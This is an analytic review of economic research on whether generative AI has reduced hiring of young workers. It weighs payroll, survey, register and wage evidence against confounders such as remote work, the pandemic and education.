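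Controlling for AI exposure reduces the remote-work estimates by about 16%, while controlling for remote work reduces the AI estimates by about 70%. According to Lambert and Schindler's diagnostics, the overlap between the two measures increases the standard errors by a factor of at most about 1.5, which is not enough to make the estimates too imprecise to be useful.

A more serious worry is that Lambert and Schindler measured remote work from what employers offered, but AI exposure from ratings of what AI could do. When a regression includes two related causes, it often attributes the effects of both to the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that even very noisy AI scores would rarely produce their result. But they simulated only random errors, and AI scores may also have systematic ones, such as missing the professional tasks that newer models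 can do.

They also compared firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms of similar exposure that had not. Relative to the second group, the first later reduced both the junior share of their hires and the share of their adverts open to people with three years' experience or less, by about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. This is better evidence than an occupational score, but companies that adopted remote work may have differed in other ways, such as by hiring too many people during the pandemic.

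#### Why the payroll records give a different answer

In the payroll records, controlling for the same measure of remote work reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of new hires after accounting for remote work.

They attribute the disagreement mainly to the data, since Lambert and Schindler relied on online profiles and job adverts. The online data also define "junior" by role, while the payroll replication defines it by the worker's age. A 35-year-old who changes careers and takes a junior position would therefore count as junior only in the online data. Nobody has yet shown which difference matters, so remote work remains a serious alternative explanation for the decline in junior hiring.

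Remote work and AI may also have acted together. In the Forked Lightning essay *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic broke up junior jobs and made routine office tasks machine-readable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work helped AI replace beginners, controlling for remote work would remove part of AI's estimated effect.

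### The pandemic boom and earlier decline

The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs began to move long before ChatGPT, so the parallel trends assumption does not hold over the full period. For 22- to 25-year-olds, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that employment in the most exposed quintile changed as follows relative to the least exposed:

| Date | Position relative to 2018–2019 |
|---|---|
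| 2018–2019 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | +13 points |
| November 2022 | About 0 |
| June 2026 | −17 points |

Exposed jobs gained 13 points when the pandemic began, then lost 30. The decline reversed the earlier gain and left exposed jobs 17 points below where they had started.

Jobs exposed to AI had returned to normal by late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years afterward. This rules out the simplest pandemic explanation, that the decline was only a return to normal.

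The decline did not speed up after ChatGPT. It averaged about 0.45 points a month between mid-2020 and November 2022 (13 points in total) and about 0.40 points a month since then (17 points in total). If the earlier decline would have continued at the same pace without AI, it could account for all of the later decline. That is a strong assumption, because much of the earlier decline probably reflected a recovery in restaurants and other in-person work, which had to end at some point. Still, the figures are compatible with a lasting change that began before ChatGPT, such as remote work.

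Firms may also have hired too many beginners in 2021. They would then have too many 26- to 30-year-olds in 2026, and might still be hiring fewer beginners as a result.

#### Technology companies

Job adverts for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. A US tax change that year required firms to spread deductions for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years. Frank and colleagues mention the tax change as a possible cause but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment.

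Both explanations apply mainly to high-skilled technical work, and neither can account for most of the payroll gap. The gap hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded computer occupations, and it was only slightly smaller when they excluded technology firms.

#### Unemployment by occupation

Frank and colleagues found that unemployment claims in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, then leveled off after ChatGPT's release. The table shows the average percentage of workers claiming benefits in some of the study's occupation groups.

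| Occupation group | AI exposure (0 to 1) | 2015–2019 | 2022 | 2023–2025 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.74 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 | +87% |
| Business and financial | 0.52 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | +39% |
| Legal | 0.49 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | +31% |
| Office and administrative | 0.60 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | +22% |
| Production | 0.13 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 5.3 | +27% |
| Installation and repair | 0.13 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | +21% |

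Among the high-skilled groups, computer workers clearly did worst. For middle-skilled workers, the comparison depends on the starting date. Since 2022, claims have risen about as much among office workers as among the much less exposed production and repair workers, which could mean that exposure made no difference to middle-skilled jobs. Compared with 2015–2019, however, claims are only about 3% lower for office workers but 22% lower for production workers and 26% lower for repair workers, which could mean that it did.

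The exact date of the turn is less certain than its general timing. Frank and colleagues ran a statistical search for breaks in the monthly data and found one in April 2022 at every level of exposure. But they required breaks to be at least 12 months apart, and in most groups the breaks from 2020 onward are exactly 12 months apart, so this rule may have influenced the dates.

Unemployment claims also miss people who were never hired. The payroll gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, so claims could level off while beginners' prospects kept getting worse. Frank and colleagues therefore examined LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were underrepresented in the most exposed jobs compared with earlier classes, and this started before ChatGPT was released. Recent classes were also underrepresented in better-paid jobs generally, which suggests that the market for graduates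 was weak for reasons that may have little to do with AI.

### Schooling and the market for graduates

People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were about 16 to 19 when the pandemic closed schools and colleges. If they learned less as a result, employers may have become more reluctant to hire them for jobs that rely on formal education. This would mainly affect entry to high-skilled occupations, but it could also affect bookkeeping and other clerical work that requires good reading and arithmetic.

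A decline in college graduates' skills cannot fully explain the payroll gap, because the gap also appears in occupations with few graduates. Learning losses in high school could still contribute to the gap in those occupations, since office clerks usually need more schooling than warehouse laborers.

If the pandemic did lasting harm to students' education, the effects should follow those students as they get older. By 2030, the effects would be visible among workers in their late twenties, while new 22-year-olds would be doing better. If AI is replacing beginners, each new group of young workers should face the same difficulty.

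Demand for graduates may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Ozimek and Goldschlag question whether young graduates have fared worse than other young people. Graduates' unemployment rate has risen more, but partly because many young people without degrees have stopped looking for work and no longer count as unemployed. The share of 22- to 25-year-olds with a job has fallen for both groups, and slightly more for those without a degree, even when students are excluded.

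These findings can be consistent with the payroll results, which are grouped by the education level of the occupation rather than of the worker. If a graduate becomes a waiter instead of an analyst, the graduate is still employed, but employment in graduate occupations is lower than it would otherwise have been.

#### Education as a confounder or a channel

Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the payroll gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points. In the sample of firms with records since 2021, it reduces the gap from 19.3 to 5.9 points. These reductions have two very different interpretations.

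Suppose AI had no effect, and employers hired fewer young people for graduate jobs because the pandemic had damaged their education. Jobs more exposed to AI employ more graduates, so employment in them would fall, and the fall would look like an effect of AI. Education would be a confounder, and controlling for it would give a better estimate of AI's effect.

If AI caused the whole decline by replacing graduates' codified knowledge, the share of graduates would be a second measure of exposure to AI. It would therefore predict which jobs shrank, and controlling for it would remove part of the effect that the researchers are trying to measure.

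Both explanations could produce the same two estimates, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 18 and 9 points as the ends of a range. This range reasonably covers the uncertainty about education, but AI's true effect could lie outside it if something else biases both estimates. For example, a growing need for home health aides would widen the gap by raising employment in the least exposed jobs.

### Separating an AI effect from a skill effect

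Graduates make up at most 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed quintile. The payroll records therefore cannot be used to compare the most and least exposed jobs directly among occupations where most workers have degrees.

The regression fills this gap indirectly. It can compare highly exposed accountants with moderately exposed schoolteachers among graduate occupations, and moderately exposed truck drivers with barely exposed housekeepers among occupations with few graduates. It then combines such comparisons, assuming that exposure has the same effect at every level of education.

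This assumes that AI affected middle-skilled and high-skilled jobs equally ($\theta = 0$), so the 9.1-point estimate cannot be used to judge which group it was worse for. The assumption also looks doubtful, because the gap in the payroll records is much wider in occupations with few graduates than in those with many.

In middle-skilled work, few clerks or electricians have a bachelor's degree. If entry-level employment fell much further for clerks than for electricians, a shock to the graduate job market would therefore be an unlikely cause. Interest rates, online banking and demand for construction could still affect the comparison, but researchers can measure these factors and test their effects.

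High-skilled work has no equally good comparison. If young lawyers, accountants and analysts all struggle at once, AI could be affecting them all, or employers could want fewer graduates for other reasons. Data on which firms adopted AI, and when, would better separate these explanations than another occupational exposure score.

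## National surveys and population registers since 2022

The payroll records cover only employers that use ADP, so the shortfall in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs might be specific to those firms. National surveys sample the whole country, and population registers cover everyone who works in it. Neither shows a large rise in unemployment in exposed occupations since 2022, but several surveys suggest that exposed jobs have become harder to get, though researchers disagree about who is affected.

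Few of these studies separate middle-skilled from high-skilled occupations. Most provide evidence about exposed workers in general or new graduates, and much less about clerks.

### Young workers in the payroll records and the American Community Survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their ADP payroll results for young workers between 2022 and 2024 against the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. They averaged the monthly payroll figures over each year so that the two sources covered the same period. Employment in the most exposed quintile grew 2.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed in the ACS, compared with 13.2 points less in the ADP sample.

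The table gives the gap for all young workers and for two broad sectors, in percentage points.

| Group | ADP | ACS | 95% interval for the ACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All young workers | −13.2 | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |

The overall ACS gap is not statistically significant, but the survey is precise enough to exclude a national gap of 13 points. The ADP figure also has some uncertainty. If its standard error were about 3.5 points, as it is for young workers in the payroll regressions, the 11-point difference between the two sources would be nearly three times the standard error of that difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

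Part-time work and self-employment do not explain this either. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues limited the ACS to full-time civilian employees to match the payroll sample more closely, the gap was −1.9 points.

The ACS and the ADP payroll records agree well in professional, information and financial services, which employ many high-skilled workers and clerks. The ACS interval there is wide, though, and is also compatible with a gap a third as large as ADP's. The two sources disagree most in education, health and public administration, where young people's employment in the most exposed jobs grew much faster than in the least exposed jobs according to the ACS, but more slowly according to ADP. Some of the exposed jobs in hospitals and schools are clerical, such as receptionist. If those jobs grew nationally, the payroll records understate young people's prospects in middle-skilled office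 work. But the sector also employs exposed professionals, and these figures do not separate them from clerical workers.

#### A change in the survey's weights

Some of the disagreement may come from the ACS itself. The Census Bureau weights each respondent to represent a number of people, so that the survey matches its population estimates. It revised its method for estimating immigration before it produced the 2024 weights. If an employed respondent represented 100 people in 2022 and a similar one represents 105 in 2024, measured employment grows by 5% even if nobody has been hired. The Bureau therefore advises researchers to compare rates and averages across these years where possible, rather than totals, which are used to calculate gaps in employment growth.

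Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison using unweighted counts of respondents. The overall gap widened from −2.2 to −4.7 points, and the positive gap in education, health and public administration shrank by 13 points, or about half. Unweighted counts are not a good replacement, because they change when some groups become more willing to answer surveys. Still, the weights could plausibly account for a few points of the disagreement, though they cannot account for most of it.

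### How ADP's firms and jobs differ from the country's

ADP's sample has relatively few shops, hotels and restaurants and a lot of manufacturers and wholesalers. Large firms are overrepresented, and hardly any have fewer than ten employees. To see how much this could matter, suppose a share $p$ of all young workers are at firms like those in the sample, and that this share is the same in exposed and unexposed jobs. The national gap is then

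$$G = p\,G_{\text{ADP}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{other}}$$

If $p$ is 40% and exposure makes no difference at other firms, the national gap is 0.4 × −13.2, or −5.3 points, which is just inside the ACS interval. The gap would match the ACS estimate of −2.2 points only if exposed jobs at other firms grew about 5 points faster than unexposed ones.

When large firms hire fewer beginners for exposed jobs, other firms may not make up the difference. But if some of those beginners find the same kind of work elsewhere, the payroll records exaggerate the national loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are particularly concerned about this second possibility because Americans have been starting far more businesses than before the pandemic, and few of these are in the sample. However, recent research suggests that startups built around AI employ relatively senior and technical people, so they are unlikely to have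 hired many of the beginners.

ADP's sample also has a larger share of workers in highly exposed occupations than the national workforce, and its least exposed workers may be in a different mix of occupations. If ADP's clients employ more warehouse laborers and fewer home health aides than other firms, for example, employment in the least exposed group may have grown at a different rate in ADP's data than nationally. The gap between the most and least exposed groups would then differ between the two sources even if the most exposed jobs did equally badly in both.

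The ACS comparison also stops in 2024. In the payroll records, the gap kept widening, to about 20.5 points by mid-2026, and roughly a third of it opened after the ACS comparison ends. For now, it seems reasonable to accept the direction of the payroll result but doubt that its size applies to the whole country.

### How large an effect a survey can detect

ACS data come out slowly, so researchers who want recent data usually use the monthly CPS, which interviews far fewer people. The CPS sample is large enough to measure national unemployment, but dividing it by age and occupation leaves few people in each group.

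Take four cells: young workers in exposed and unexposed jobs, each before and after ChatGPT. If a simple random survey finds $n$ people in each cell, the standard error of the gap in employment growth is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The last column of the table is 2.8 times the standard error.

| People in each cell | Standard error of the gap | Gap detected 80% of the time |
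|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 points | 40 points |
| 1,800 | 4.7 points | 13 points |
| 80,000 | 0.7 points | 2 points |

A survey with 200 people in each cell would usually miss a gap as large as the one in the payroll records. Detecting a 2-point gap, like the one in the American Community Survey, would require 80,000 people in each cell. Testing whether the gap is 13 points wider for young middle-skilled workers than for young high-skilled workers would require eight cells of about 3,600 people each.

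Actual surveys are somewhat less precise than this, because they sample clusters of neighboring households and weight some respondents more than others. The CPS also interviews the same households several times, so twelve months of data provide less than twelve times as much information as one month. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis in the CPS, they found a lot of noise.

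Most studies using the Current Population Survey (CPS) look at broader groups than beginners, or at unemployment instead of employment, and both choices can hide an effect on beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 were 7.4% of the payroll sample, so a 19% shortfall among them equals only about 1.4% of the workers in exposed jobs. The CPS also assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never worked has no occupation, and one who wanted to be an analyst but became a waiter counts as an employed waiter, so neither raises the unemployment rate of analysts.

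### Unemployment at all ages

In *AI and Jobs: The Final Word*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment across quintiles of AI exposure and concluded that AI had not made exposed workers more likely to be unemployed. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research extended their analysis into 2026, using Felten's AI exposure score. It found that the unemployment rate had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed quintile and 0.85 points in the least exposed.

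Displaced workers who stop looking for a job do not count as unemployed, so Eckhardt and Goldschlag also checked what share of workers had left the labor force a year later. This share was lowest in the most exposed group and had been roughly flat since 2022. They also tried other exposure scores, and Brookings notes that the broad conclusions held with small differences.

This is good evidence against mass displacement. If AI had put 5% of exposed workers of all ages out of work and most were still looking for jobs, unemployment would have risen by several percentage points more in the top exposure quintile than in the bottom one. The same data are much weaker evidence against the payroll result. If a fifth of the missing beginners were unemployed and had previously worked in an exposed occupation, they would add about 0.3 percentage points to unemployment in those occupations (a fifth of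 1.4%). A slightly weaker job market for builders or warehouse workers could hide that increase.

The comparison also depends on whether we measure the rise in unemployment in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting rate. Exposed workers normally have lower unemployment. If their rate had been 2% in 2022 and the least exposed workers' rate 5% (invented figures), the increases above would be proportional rises of 39% and 17%, a considerably worse result for exposed workers.

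These results have little bearing on middle-skilled work because comparing the top and bottom quintiles of Felten's score is close to comparing lawyers with laborers.

#### The Yale Budget Lab

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, regularly checks whether AI is changing the US labor market. Its analysis of October 14, 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found no clear sign that changes in the mix of occupations had followed AI's arrival. An earlier report from the lab, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had changed very little, and that the share of unemployed people coming from exposed jobs was not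 rising.

The payroll result would be hard to see in the mix of occupations. About 57% of young workers in the ADP sample were in the two most exposed quintiles, and they made up about 4.2% of workers of all ages. If 19% of them had moved to less exposed jobs, only 0.8% of all workers would have changed occupation. The mix of occupations changes by more than that for many other reasons, so the lab's finding does not rule out an effect of this size on young workers. It does make a rapid reorganization of the whole labor market unlikely.

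The share of workers in highly exposed jobs can also stay steady while the mix of occupations within that group changes greatly. If insurance companies dismissed 1,000 claims clerks and banks hired 1,000 financial analysts, and both occupations counted as highly exposed, the share would stay the same even though middle-skilled workers had lost jobs and high-skilled workers had gained them. We therefore can't use the overall share to compare the two skill groups.

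### College graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the CPS to track unemployment among 22- to 25-year-olds whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer studying. They concentrated on June, July and August, when graduates enter the job market and their unemployment rate is normally almost 2 percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They thought 2026 might be the first summer in which enough firms used AI for its effects to be visible.

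Unemployment among these graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree.

Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but had not looked for one recently enough to be officially unemployed. Including these "sidelined unemployed" raised the unemployment rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but this broader rate also did not increase significantly in 2026. They then tested whether unemployment that summer was related to AI exposure and to remote work across occupations. They found some evidence of a relationship with remote work, which fits Lambert and Schindler's explanation for the decline in junior hiring better than it fits an explanation based on AI.

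The study is a useful check on predictions of a sudden collapse, but it could miss a moderate effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that the CPS reached 1,500 of these graduates in the summer of 2026 and 6,000 in the four earlier summers combined, and that 8% of them were unemployed. The change would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the survey would reliably detect only a rise of 2.2 points or more. Comparing graduates with another group adds noise. In the payroll records, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%. If half of that loss showed up as unemployment, the rate would rise by about 1 point, too little for the survey to detect reliably in this example.

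Comparing with earlier summers could also understate AI's effect. Most of the payroll gap had already opened by 2025, and if AI has gradually made it harder for graduates to find work since 2023, some of the effect is already in those earlier summers. Graduate unemployment was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited by SIEPR.

Young people without a degree are also an imperfect comparison group. In the payroll records, the gap by exposure was widest in occupations with few graduates. If AI made it harder both for graduates to become analysts and for non-graduates to become receptionists, unemployment could rise similarly in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. The study therefore has no separate result for middle-skilled work, and it might miss an effect on high-skilled work if AI affected middle-skilled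 work too.

#### Graduates with exposed majors

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared college majors and found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because some took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

Sorting people by major has an advantage over sorting them by occupation because it includes people who never got into the occupation they trained for. An accounting graduate who works in a restaurant, for example, is still grouped with other accounting graduates.

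This result can be consistent with Fairlie and Wu's. If the most exposed majors accounted for a fifth of graduates and the others were unaffected, a 5-point fall in the employment rate of that fifth would lower the rate for all graduates by 1 point, which the CPS could easily miss. But a slump in one industry could also affect some majors more than others. Computer science is presumably among the most exposed majors, and its graduates also faced the end of the technology industry's hiring boom. The comparison also includes only people with degrees, so it doesn't cover most people who become clerks.

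### Finding a job takes longer

In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (November 2026), Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, scored occupations by how exposed their tasks are to what AI can do. Unlike Eckhardt and Goldschlag, Kaymak found that unemployment has risen more in the more exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, though they are not losing or leaving their jobs any faster.

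To see how this raises unemployment, let $s$ be the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and $f$ the share of unemployed people who find a job. If both stay constant for long enough, the unemployment rate settles at

$$u = \frac{s}{s+f}$$

With a monthly separation rate $s$ of 1% and a monthly job-finding rate $f$ of 30%, unemployment is 3.2% and the average search lasts a little over three months. If $f$ falls to 25% with no increase in layoffs, unemployment rises to 3.8% and the average search lasts four months.

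This finding resembles the drop in hiring in the payroll records. It is harder to reconcile with SIEPR's figures, in which unemployment rose slightly less in the most exposed quintile. Different ways of measuring exposure may explain some of the disagreement. Comparing only the most and least exposed quintiles also leaves out the occupations in between. Until someone runs both methods on the same data, the claim that unemployment has risen more among exposed workers is only moderately certain.

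Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond supports the claim that job finding has slowed. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found that the rate at which unemployed people find jobs had fallen more in highly exposed occupations. It had also fallen most for people with stable employment histories. This is surprising if AI mainly affects beginners, but experienced workers can keep their jobs as before while the few who lose them struggle to find another. That effect would barely show up in a payroll study of total employment.

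AI is not the main reason job finding has slowed overall. In a follow-up, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso calculated that less exposed workers accounted for about half of the national decline in job finding since mid-2023. The decline was steepest among exposed workers with stable histories, but that group is too small to explain the total. Borovičková and Macaluso call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor. Even that may overstate AI's role, because exposure overlaps closely with remote work and education.

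#### A disagreement about young workers

Economists at the Dallas Fed also found that employment had fallen more in exposed occupations, but only for younger workers. They traced this mainly to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labor force, as students often do when they graduate. Layoffs were not the main cause, and neither was a low job-finding rate among the unemployed, which Kaymak emphasizes.

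Timing may explain some of the difference between the Dallas analysis and Kaymak's. The Dallas analysis dates from when the payroll researchers estimated the decline at 13%, so it uses older data. Employers might have stopped recruiting students first and become slower to hire the unemployed only later. The two studies also measure different outcomes. A student who stays out of the labor force lowers employment without adding to unemployment.

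Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in the number of people who want a job but are not looking for one, which suggests that graduates were not increasingly stuck outside the labor force. The beginners missing from exposed occupations could instead have taken less exposed jobs, or they could be people without degrees who would once have gone into clerical work. The second possibility would matter a lot for middle-skilled occupations. Testing it would require a study comparing how young people without degrees enter office jobs and the skilled trades.

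Kaymak told a business audience that the job-finding rate of young college graduates has been falling since about 2000, while that of high school graduates has held steady (*Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says*, Business Journal Daily). AI cannot explain a 20-year trend, though Kaymak thinks it might have contributed to a recent acceleration. In a study that compares exposed and unexposed occupations only since 2022, the continuation of this trend could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. This mistake is less likely for middle-skilled jobs because the rate for high school graduates has been steady.

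#### Anthropic's study of observed usage

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) measures exposure with Massenkoff and McCrory's score, which is based on observed use of Claude. It found no systematic increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but it found suggestive evidence that employers had slowed hiring of younger workers in exposed occupations. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that the slowdown was among 22- to 25-year-olds.

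The two findings are compatible because a young person who was never hired into an occupation does not necessarily become unemployed in it. The agreement with the payroll records adds some support because the exposure score is different, although it is partly built from the same 2023 ratings. Anthropic itself treats the hiring result as tentative, and that result is weak evidence on its own.

The most exposed workers on this score tend to be older, better educated and better paid than other workers, and are more likely to be women. The average exposed worker is therefore closer to high-skilled than to middle-skilled. But the group can still include many clerks, and a single hiring estimate for the whole group cannot show whether the slowdown was among young clerks, young analysts or both.

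### Population registers in Denmark

Sampling error is the main weakness of the Current Population Survey (CPS), and a register of every worker in a country has almost none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal way to check their results would be with frequently updated data on all employment, including each worker's age and occupation, but they do not have such data for the United States.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied Denmark, where they could link data on workers' use of AI to the firms that employed them. According to SIEPR's summary, AI changed which tasks people did and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings.

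The Danish data are valuable because they measure adoption. They distinguish accountants who use AI from those who do not, whereas an exposure score is the same for every accountant. They also cover both hours and earnings, so they would show a cut in working time even if the number of jobs stayed stable.

The Danish result is strongest as evidence against the idea that workers who use AI quickly earn a lot more or quickly lose their jobs. It is less relevant to the payroll finding. People who were not hired cannot use AI at work, so a comparison of workers who do and do not use it can find no effect even while employers recruit fewer beginners. The comparison would also miss effects on everyone in an occupation. For example, if AI lowers the price of bookkeeping, it also affects bookkeepers who avoid it. The paper also dates from 2025, before AI agents could do many of the tasks they now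 do.

US firms' reports are consistent with the Danish data. According to SIEPR, only 5% of firms in the Census Bureau's business survey said AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. About a fifth of firms in the survey used AI. However, these percentages give every firm equal weight, and large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers affected could be higher.

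SIEPR's summary of the Danish study gives one conclusion for all workers, which could hide a gain for professionals and a loss for clerks. Storm and colleagues used German administrative records that separate workers by skill level, but the records end in 2023, when few firms had used generative AI for long. A register study that follows young clerks, electricians and accountants separately through 2026 would be far more informative about the two skill groups than another survey of all exposed workers.

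## Hourly wages in exposed occupations

Workers in AI-exposed occupations earn more per hour than other workers, but they already did before generative AI existed. The evidence conflicts on whether their pay has grown more slowly since 2022. Pay for new hires in exposed jobs appears to have fallen behind. Base pay in the ADP payroll records has changed much less than employment, and average weekly pay has risen unusually fast in computer systems design, one of the more exposed industries.

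### Higher pay that predates AI

Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025) compared occupations' AI exposure with their hourly wages in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, written for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank. They measured exposure by each occupation's share of conversations with Claude, giving more weight to tasks that workers do often. They took wages from the 2024 Current Population Survey and controlled for education, age, industry and other characteristics. They report that a 1% increase in exposure predicts 0.5% higher hourly wages, a relationship they call small.

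It is unclear whether the coefficient is 0.5 or 0.005. The regression relates the logarithm of wages to the logarithm of exposure, so doubling an occupation's exposure would be associated with 41% higher pay if the coefficient is 0.5 and 0.35% higher pay if it is 0.005. The smaller value fits the paper's description of the effect as small much better.

In another regression, they separated automation use from complementary use. Automation use predicted lower wages and complementary use predicted higher ones, with coefficients of −0.023 and +0.025 on the same reading. Writing $A$ for automation use and $C$ for complementary use, we can rearrange the result as

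$$0.025\ln C - 0.023\ln A = 0.024\ln\frac{C}{A} + 0.001(\ln C + \ln A)$$

Nearly all of the relationship between AI use and hourly wages comes from the ratio of complementary to automation use. An occupation with twice the ratio pays about 1.7% more, while the total amount of AI use is barely related to wages.

The ten occupations where complementary use of AI most exceeds automation use pay $55 an hour on average, compared with $33 in the ten where automation use most exceeds complementary use. We can't infer from this difference that AI raised anyone's pay. College teachers and software developers are in the first group, and both were well paid long before Anthropic released Claude in 2023. Steele and Cruz likewise found that exposure rose with salary in data from 2022.

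Controlling for education does not remove this problem, because people with the same degree can have very different skills. People in well-paid jobs may also be more likely to try Claude. Equitable Growth warns in *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* that most studies linking exposure to employment cannot separate AI from other influences on the economy. The same caution applies to pay, especially when a comparison uses only one year of wages.

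### When average pay rises without a raise

Changes in pay are more informative than levels, but average pay can change even when nobody's pay does. Suppose a firm employs ten senior analysts at $50 an hour and ten junior analysts at $30, so the average is $40. It stops hiring juniors, and five of them leave. The average for the remaining fifteen is

$$\frac{10 \times 50 + 5 \times 30}{15} \approx 43.33$$

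Average pay at the firm has risen by 8.3% because it stopped hiring beginners, although no one received a raise. A researcher who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that AI had made analysts more valuable.

The composition effect can also lower average starting pay. If a firm starts hiring less experienced people, the average falls even if the firm would still offer any given applicant the same wage as before.

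One remedy is to calculate each person's wage growth and then average those growth rates, which gives zero in the example. In real data, the Cleveland Fed's *Aggregation Matters for Wage Growth* reports that wage growth calculated this way is significantly higher than growth in average hourly earnings. This is presumably in part because workers earn more as they gain experience, while average earnings are held down as lower-paid beginners replace well-paid retirees. But following individuals leaves out anyone who lost a job or never got one, so it cannot replace data on hiring.

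The fall in the number of beginners in the payroll records is probably too small to distort average pay much. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the ADP sample. If their share of exposed jobs also started at 7.4%, an 11% fall in their numbers and 4% growth in total employment would reduce it to about 6.3%. If they earned 30% less than everyone else, this change would raise average pay in exposed jobs by about 0.3%. A pay gap of several percent would require another explanation or a much larger change in who works in these jobs.

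### Expert and inexpert tasks

In David Autor and Neil Thompson's theory of expertise, pay and employment can move in opposite directions for reasons other than statistical accident. The effect of technology depends on whether the tasks it removes are harder or easier than the ones it leaves.

A claims clerk at an insurance company copies details from forms, which a new employee can learn in a week, and decides whether unusual claims are covered, which takes years to learn. A financial analyst collects figures, which is fairly easy, and judges what a company is worth, which is harder. The table applies the theory to both jobs.

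| Job | What AI takes over | What is left | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk | Copying details from forms | Judging unusual claims | Rises | Falls |
| Claims clerk | Judging unusual claims | Chasing missing documents | Falls | Rises |
| Financial analyst | Collecting figures | Valuing companies | Rises | Falls |
| Financial analyst | Valuing companies | Collecting and checking figures | Falls | Rises |

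Pay rises if fewer people can do the remaining work and falls if more people can. The employment column applies when the total amount of work stays about the same. If AI also leaves much less for people to do, employment can fall in all four rows.

Autor and Thompson tested the theory on about four decades of changes in US occupations. Pay rose and employment fell where automation had removed inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened where it had removed expert ones. The data cover older technology, so the findings support the theory but don't show which tasks AI will take over.

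The theory therefore does not make one prediction for clerical work and another for professional work. It does suggest a difference between beginners and experienced workers in the same occupation, as Davis points out in a February 2026 Dallas Fed article, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*. Textbook knowledge is the expert part of a new graduate's job but the inexpert part of the job for a colleague with twenty years of practice. A tool that supplies it could lower the graduate's pay and raise the colleague's.

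Average pay can also rise while employment falls simply because a firm stops hiring juniors. To check whether this explains the rise, researchers need to know whether pay rose for workers with the same experience.

### Pay growth since 2022

Davis compared employment and average weekly pay by industry since the fall of 2022, using Felten's score to identify the most exposed industries. The pay figures are not adjusted for inflation.

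| Industry group | Employment | Average weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | +2.5% | +7.5% |
| Most exposed tenth of industries | −1% | +8.5% |
| Computer systems design | −5% | +16.7% |

If AI were only replacing workers in these industries, we would expect pay to weaken along with employment. A change in the mix of workers could explain some of the difference. If computer systems design had lost 5% of its workers and all of them had earned half the average, average pay would have risen by 2.6%, well short of the industry's 9.2-point lead over the national average. But the industry may also have replaced lower-paid workers with higher-paid ones, which would not show up in the fall in total employment. Weekly pay can also rise because people work longer hours.

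Across 205 occupations, Davis found practically no overall relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022, but the relationship differed between occupations with high and low experience premiums. The experience premium is the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners in the same occupation. The median premium is 40%. It is below 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents and above 100% for lawyers, credit analysts and insurance underwriters.

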